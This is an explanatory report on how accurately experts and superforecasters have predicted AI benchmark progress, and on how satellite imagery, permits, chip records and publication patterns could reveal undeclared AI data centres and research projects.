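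*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the best model got 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely.

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt thought even that was fast. Google's result passed 50% three years earlier than they expected. It came out on the day the forecasts were due, and the 2022 forecast would have looked much better if Google had published the result a day later.

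Hypermind's software made the misses look somewhat worse by limiting how wide a range forecasters could give. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but he was fairly sure it would not have covered the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

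The forecasts for the other two tests had smaller errors. AI improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly than expected at resisting doctored images.

A year later the record was mixed. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that both results fell near the middle of his ranges. The crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, though Steinhardt estimated that combining two methods already published at the time would have given 74.2%.

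### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. In 2022 a tournament on risks to humanity brought some of them together with specialists, 169 people in all. Outcomes are known for 38 of its 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On the AI questions, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

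| Outcome | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, likewise found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

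The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues assembled from programming contests (*LiveCodeBench Pro*, 2025). According to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*, 99.9% of contestants fail to solve these problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

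The experts' median was too low, but how far off it was is uncertain, because a score of 33% is five problems out of 15. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about 5% of the time. The forecast was about the best score by any model, and if five such models took the test independently, there would be a 22% chance that at least one solved five or more. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them. The number of problems that at least one model could solve had therefore gone from three to five.

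A median also gives little information about the range of outcomes the panel thought possible. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement among experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected scores of at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030.

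The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon has not yet been resolved. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best figure at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

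That is below the forecast, so the forecast isn't yet an underestimate. But more than four-fifths of the expected rise happened in under three weeks. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would pass 3.4 hours within a month of that date. Whether the forecast turns out to be too low also depends on whether METR can still measure the best models.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

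The best evidence against a general habit of underestimating AI comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Its 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
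|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

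Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high, and the Cybench forecast was much too low. The respondents had an advantage over Hypermind's forecasters because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey. Anyone who answered after that had already seen more than half of the year's rise in that score.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than others, but were about equally accurate. Good forecasts one year didn't guarantee good ones the next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon AI would reach that year, but by early March her forecast already seemed clearly too low, as she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

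*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. It describes AI automating AI research, after which capability rises very fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that ratio held, events the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would take 37 months and come in May 2028.

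The 65% figure averages measures that varied widely. AI Futures Project told a reader that its team had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025 because a METR study that found AI slowing them down had not yet appeared. AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario's forecast, according to a reply from the *AI 2027* team on the blog Second Thoughts. Even at 65% of its pace, the scenario has AI progressing far faster than the panel's median expert expects.

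*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade. This mistake matters to anyone watching rivals, because the essay underestimated how well developers outside the leading closed laboratories would keep up.

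Forecasts of when AGI itself will arrive have moved both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks named forecasters and finds that they moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, all but one of those who changed their dates moved them later, and everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI", a lower bar than AGI, also moved later between 2025 and 2026. Forecasters who move a date later now think their previous date was too early, which is weaker evidence of a mistake than a missed deadline. But if people always underestimated AI, their dates should keep moving earlier, and these didn't.

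### Why forecasters might guess too low

A popular explanation is that people expect linear progress while AI improves exponentially. The 2025 survey only partly supports this. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts ignored the existing trend and said only that the test looked hard. But many did expect revenue to grow exponentially, assuming growth of two or three times a year when the actual figure was about 4.8 times.

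The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's measure is consistent with either exponential or linear growth. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours in April gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, and a straight line drawn from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes in late November 2025 gives about 3.3. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. The experts may have used the right kind of curve with an outdated growth rate, as happens when forecasters rely on the long-run average after a trend has recently sped up.

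Forecasters may also anchor on current failures and stay too close to the latest score. The MATH and LiveCodeBench forecasts fit this explanation, since both predicted small gains from a very low base. A participant in Steinhardt's contest guessed that Hypermind worsened the anchoring by displaying current scores beside the questions. In the 2025 survey, some respondents with low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified had started from an outdated 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%. This is direct evidence that an outdated starting point lowers a forecast, but the broader claim about anchoring is conjecture. A proper test would show different current scores to randomly chosen groups, which none of these contests did.

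There is better evidence that forecasters overlook new ways of using and training models. When Hypermind's forecasters predicted MATH scores, the published results came from models that didn't write out their reasoning or compare several attempts at an answer. Scores next rose by about 18 points, to 69.6% in 2023. Steinhardt attributed roughly six of those points to a larger model and eight to training it on step-by-step worked solutions. Forecasters who considered only larger models would have missed much of the gain.

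Tools raised scores further. Two months after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code had scored 84.3% on MATH, although the contest's rules did not allow calculators. This explanation is incomplete, since Steinhardt found that the 2023 rise on MMLU came mainly from larger models.

Demanding definitions explain late AGI dates well, but they can't explain a low forecast of a test score. The expert panel's definition requires an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert forecast for this is 2050, if it happens this century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform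 people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording the same definition moved estimates by 10 to 15 years.

The answers a survey offers also matter. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum described a major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. One question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 but no "none of these" option, so respondents who expected less progress than in the slow scenario could not say so. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after critics found a separate problem with how it had presented answers to that question.

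Forecasting errors are also correlated across questions, which makes a few surprises look like many. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Only if the outcomes were independent could these likelihood ratios be multiplied, giving 65, which would be very strong evidence for trusting the specialists on AI. Better language models probably drove all four outcomes, and if they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to three.

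A forecast of a public score is partly a forecast of what companies will disclose. Many respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because the scores might bring unwelcome scrutiny, but the companies published them. Companies can also disclose results late. One participant withdrew from the MMLU questions in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Part of what surprised other forecasters in 2023 was therefore late disclosure, which made progress look more sudden than it was.

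### Whether memorable surprises exaggerate the pattern

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat it as a general rule that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. People remember surprises such as the MATH result and the Olympiad gold medal more readily than roughly accurate forecasts, so a fair count of how often progress beat forecasts has to use questions chosen before anyone knew the answers.

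The first year of Steinhardt's contest and the 2025 survey together provide nine such benchmark questions, with seven results above the forecast and two below. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, seven or more would be above the forecast 9% of the time. The questions overlap, as in the 2022 tournament, so the evidence is weaker than this figure implies. In two of the seven cases, the forecast was almost correct. The tendency for results to exceed forecasts is probably real for benchmarks, but it is smaller than the famous cases suggest.

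Checking forecasts before their deadline also makes forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, even if they are unbiased. A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can be proved too low as soon as one model beats it, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Suppose ten forecasts share that deadline, five too low and five too high. By June several of the low ones may already have failed, while all five of the high ones are still open, so a count of misses would include only underestimates. The panel's LiveCodeBench forecast failed within weeks, but it is only one of many questions the panel has answered.

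Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. This supports starting a forecast from the current trend, although many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such rules naturally predict well.

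### AI models as forecasters

If human forecasters keep getting AI progress wrong, AI models might eventually do better. They have improved quickly on general questions about world events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in about a year on ForecastBench, which ranks human and AI forecasters, as language models moved ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 the best standard models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's crowd but were still far behind its professional forecasters.

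AI models do much worse at forecasting science. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. The researchers asked six models about advances made after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date, every model scored close to 50%, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

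The models also dated advances too late. The median error ranged from four months for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues scored each date with this formula:

score = e^(−0.1 × months of error)

The models dated advances in AI most accurately, with an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.20 for chemistry. If every date had been wrong by the same amount, those scores would mean errors of about seven months for AI and 16 months for chemistry.

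Some of this lateness comes from the test itself, because the dating questions cover only advances that happened by March 2026. Suppose two advances are each as likely to arrive in 2025 as in 2029, and a sensible forecaster says 2027 for both. One arrives in 2025 and is included in the test, but the other hasn't happened yet, so it is left out. The forecaster appears to be two years late despite having no bias. A separate question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026 the best score on a version of OSWorld was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted, though this is only one case.

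People were better than GPT-4o at predicting whether each of 100 advances in AI would happen when both saw the same evidence. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the model. Many of the advances were already public at the time of the study, though, and participants were only asked to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people would fare against the best current models.

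Better information before the event might not be enough to date AI advances accurately. When GPT-5.4 could search material published before its cutoff, its score for dating advances rose by 0.07. When it could search everything, including reports of the advances themselves, the score rose by a further 0.44.

### Gaps in the methods

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, reviewed AGI forecasting in April 2026. They found that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking whether stated probabilities are right, tests that don't saturate, continuous insight into what models can do, and independent checks of influential models. (By their own account, language models wrote most of the first draft, which people then checked and revised.)

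The first gap applies mainly to AGI. Forecasters now have dozens of resolved questions about AI's progress over a year or two, but success on those may not carry over to forecasts of AGI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risks. *AI 2027* illustrates the last gap, because the team that wrote its predictions also graded them and decided how to average the results.

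Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues call these methods independent and take some reassurance from their agreement. But everyone who uses them sees the same model releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several separate findings would be.

Sarma and colleagues recommend continuously watching several indicators, using methods that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends. They consider the extent to which AI has automated AI research the most relevant to rapid gains. Laboratories can measure this directly, but outsiders have to infer it from indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues expect to be far less reliable.

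## Physical signs of undeclared AI computing

A large AI data centre uses a lot of land and electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Building one also involves local officials, construction firms and chip suppliers. Analysts outside the project can look for signs of this in satellite images, public records and sales figures.

Epoch AI uses three features together to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof; rows of backup generators beside it; and a nearby substation that connects it to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building of similar size with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. A single feature can mislead, since a substation next to a large building may serve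 its neighbours.

Infrared images show heat, which can indicate whether a finished site is running. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images taken from space, released one of a large data centre in Texas with a resolution of 3.5 metres. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, SatVu said the image showed which rooftop chillers and transformers were active. The site was mining bitcoin, so heat can show that a lot of equipment is running without showing that it is running AI.

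Electricity use also doesn't reliably distinguish AI data centres from other facilities. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because the servers, networks and cooling need power too. It draws that power day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. But smelters, paper mills and cold stores also run around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts (GW), roughly half that of all the AI data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue.

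### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI's search for data centres usually begins with a lead from a company announcement, news report, social media post or another database. In one case, Epoch's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

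They then estimate how much computing power the site can support. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI calls cooling "a very useful clue" to power consumption. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to match the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans, then calculates:

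IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives the number of chips. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

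At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

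Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Omaha means between about 170 and 330 MW. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. But it had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so the model may be less accurate at new sites. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

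Permits provide a separate check. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators, their capacity and the site's owner. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some countries publish fewer such documents, possibly including the rivals an observer most wants to check.

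Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking it because they show little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Epoch AI's results partly address the limitation on power. Analysts still have to get the type of chip from sales data or the owner's statements, and the tenant is often secret even when the building is well known.

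Images also help check developers' claims. In April 2025 Khazna Data Centers announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the announcement with an image taken 18 days earlier, in which the foundations were still unfinished. The steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an observer who relied on the announcement would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

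Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 temporary gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although officials had offered permits for only 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12.

Construction also gives early warning of a developer's future computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracked would take between one and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction began. It forecast that xAI's second site, Colossus 2, would be the most powerful of 2026, with computing power equal to 1.4 million H100 equivalents. In late November 2026, Colossus 2 had the most computing power of any site in Epoch AI's catalogue, but its 1.1 million was about a fifth less than forecast.

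### How much of the world's AI computing outsiders have found

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026 for the Existential Risk Observatory, say that Epoch AI had identified the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That percentage dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI launched its catalogue of sites. The catalogue then covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100 equivalents. In late November 2026 it listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, and by 3 December Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

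The other half isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI focuses on large sites, mostly in the United States and mostly opened since 2024, and says data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Its coverage tripled in about a year, so a site's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of concealment. The catalogue is also a poor guide to how well outsiders would find a secret site, because many of its entries started from a public announcement or news report.

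Analysts can link more chips to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million were attributed to China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. The two think much of this remainder could also be traced, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

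That limit is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI estimates each company's share from financial reports, investment figures and analysts' estimates, rather than by tracking individual chips to their buyers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the organization found it had overstated the "Other" owners' holdings by about a million H100e because it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips. The error was about as large as the whole estimate of unaccounted-for chips, which is also sensitive to estimates of smuggling. The ownership estimates also don't show where the chips are or what they are used for. A known owner could have an undeclared site, so the limit holds only if every known owner is open about its chips.

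### Why small sites are hard to recognise

The best public test of whether a computer can recognise data centres in satellite images comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it correctly identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The 100% detection rate above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites in the sample. If there were 20, a classifier with a true detection rate of 86% would still have a 5% chance of finding them all. With 100 sites, the equivalent rate is 97%. The result for small sites is also uncertain, since a classifier that finds half of such sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could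 begin to fail anywhere in that range.

There are physical reasons to expect a drop somewhere around there. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes, assuming one kilowatt per H100e:

| Computing power | Electricity | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
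| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with computing power equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips (10,000 H100e) needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual enough to attract attention. The cooling equipment for a 1,000 H100e site is commonplace, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible to detect a 100 H100e site from the air or from space.

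Sites of a given size are also becoming more capable. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100e, compared with about 8,400 at Omaha's present efficiency. If images can reveal only sites above 10 MW, the computing power that could go unnoticed at one site will nearly triple in two years. Better algorithms would also let a developer do more with each chip.

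Using a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said the most capable systems need at least 8 to 16 chips to run, or 72 or more for some designs. Satellite images can therefore help an observer estimate whether a rival could train a frontier model, but they can't rule out that the rival has one.

The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding even large sites. It considers satellite images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and better for monitoring known sites than for discovering new ones. It says some large data centres look too generic to find without already knowing where they are, and that automated detection is still mostly an idea. Yet Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* gives an estimate for a site with only 16 MW, where analysts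 could count 17 cooling units on the roof of an unfinished building.

These findings are compatible because recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a country for one. An observer needs to know the detection probability, which is the chance that outsiders would notice a project of a given size within a given period if it existed. Suppose analysts examine clear, recent images of 70% of the places where a large site might be and recognise 95% of the sites they look at. Their detection probability is 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%, well below the classifier's score. Clouds, the cost of images and a shortage of trained analysts reduce the share of places they can examine.

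All these rates apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment would lower them by an unknown amount. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e. They also acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e threshold is based only on Clymer's analysis, and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites than public researchers can.

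### False alarms

An observer needs to know how often a test flags innocent sites as well as its detection rate, because nearly all the sites in any large search are innocent.

Suppose that five of 20,000 candidate sites are hidden AI data centres. A total of 20,000 is realistic for small sites, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide. If a test flags 99% of the hidden sites and 1% of the others, it will probably flag all five hidden sites and about 200 others, so only about 2.4% of the flagged sites will be hidden AI data centres.

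The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the test, the odds that a given site is a hidden data centre are about 1 to 4,000. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 99% ÷ 1%, or 99, which raises the odds to about 1 to 40. The flag is strong evidence, but the starting odds were so low that the site is still probably not a hidden data centre.

A second test with the same accuracy can change this, provided that it makes different mistakes:

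| Search | Hidden sites flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged sites that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test of 20,000 sites | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Two independent tests | 4.9 | 2 | 71% |
| Two tests, with half the first test's false alarms certain to recur | 4.9 | 101 | 4.6% |
| One test of 1,000 large sites | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The third row shows how much the value of a second test depends on its independence from the first. Aircraft photographs are sharper than satellite images, but both show only the outside of a building, so a hospital with unusually large chillers could look like a data center in both. Electricity records are a better second test because they measure power use rather than appearance.

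Large sites are easier to search for, even with an equally accurate test, because fewer candidates produce fewer false alarms (last row). Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, though they say it is probably too low. The 99% detection rate is also plausible only for large sites. It is far too high for the smallest, so a real search of all 20,000 would miss more hidden sites than that rate implies, as well as flagging many innocent ones.

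A real data centre can also be a false alarm if it does ordinary computing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) tries to tell them apart using public information about each facility's infrastructure. It trains a model on sites with public evidence of AI use and treats the rest as unknown, since a site may be used for AI without any public evidence of it. The paper describes the result as a screen that picks out groups of sites where evidence of AI is more common, not as a verdict on any one site.

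A screen with many false alarms can still save a lot of work. In the example above, it reduces the search from 20,000 sites to about 205. If a new high-resolution image costs $1,000, photographing the flagged sites again would cost about $205,000, compared with $20 million for all of them. A flag from this first screen is not enough evidence to accuse a rival.

### What a government can do alone and what needs cooperation

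A government can buy or take satellite images without a rival's permission. Scher and Thiergart rate both visual and infrared satellite monitoring as feasible within a year. The government can also read company announcements, foreign news, and any public permits and sales figures. Together, these sources are enough to track the construction of very large sites and to list smaller ones that deserve a closer look.

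Most ways of confirming a suspicion require access. Survey aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, and electricity records must come from the utility. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already use methods of this kind to detect underground construction.

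*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes how these methods could work together under a treaty. Inspectors would visit suspect sites identified from satellite images, news reports and social media posts. A data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips, so the private records of those components' suppliers might reveal a site that is missing from the chip makers' records. Even so, Baker and colleagues expect that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to detect with these methods. Whistleblowers and other human sources could provide leads that the physical signs would not.

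According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks that with full cooperation the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. They would inspect large data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nobody has tested such an arrangement, and the estimate depends on both governments making their companies share their records. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would still be about 300,000, roughly 1.5 times the number of H100 equivalents in Google's Omaha data centre.

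## Signs from people, publications and released models

Satellite images and sales records can help locate chips, but much of the research that improves AI needs very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Measured in total calculations, the threshold was about 10^21, which eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would finish in under four days.

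Scher calls a cluster that small "effectively undetectable". Koopmanschap and Barten thought overhead detection was infeasible even for the smallest site they considered, which has more than ten times as many chips.

Research is easier to notice once it reaches large-scale testing. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers have to test the promising ones at scale. A hidden group could find ideas with a handful of chips but would need far more to learn which were worth using. How many more is unclear, because there is no settled public estimate of how much a shortage of computing power slows frontier research.

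People who can do AI research are scarcer than small clusters of chips. Scher estimates that there are roughly tens of thousands of them, though the estimates he cites range from thousands (technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers and chip company employees). An observer could follow the public careers of tens of thousands of people, at least in outline. This would help much less once AI systems did most of the research, because a hidden project would then need chips and a capable model but few experts.

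### Hiring, publications and rumours

Hiring by an AI company is weak evidence of a hidden project, because AI companies hire all the time. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that an organisation is running a hidden project, and then sees it recruit a dozen well-known researchers in a year. If 80% of organisations with hidden projects would do that, and 40% of ordinary AI companies would too, the likelihood ratio is 2 and her estimate rises only to 18%. If the organisation has no known AI work, such hiring might happen only 5% of the time without a hidden project. The ratio is then 16, and her estimate rises from 10% to 64%.

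Departures are just as ambiguous. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people would readily accept that job cuts were meant to create a smaller, stronger team.

A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew that conclusion about American nuclear scientists in 1942. But AI companies now keep many of their methods private for commercial reasons, so a researcher who joins one may stop publishing even if the company has no secret project. If fifty researchers at one company stop publishing at once, a single change in its publication policy could explain all fifty cases, so they aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence.

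Published work is still worth reading. The International Atomic Energy Agency systematically analyses scientific literature when it checks for undeclared nuclear activity, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. He expects it to catch people who break rules openly, for example by publishing banned research because they object to the ban. It would be much less useful for detecting a project that publishes nothing.

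All these signs would be stronger if an international ban made some AI research a crime. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would then fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. An organisation would have far fewer innocent reasons to hire a dozen specialists.

Rumours spread quickly in a field this small, but they can be wrong in important details. One rumour in 2026 concerned the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made a breakthrough on related problems on 15 August.

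By 1 September, OpenAI had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company then set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems. The successful group, with about 10,000 AI agents running at once, produced a solution to Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the effort started. When OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians behind the rumoured result to offer a joint announcement, it learned that they had solved a different problem, about fluids without viscosity.

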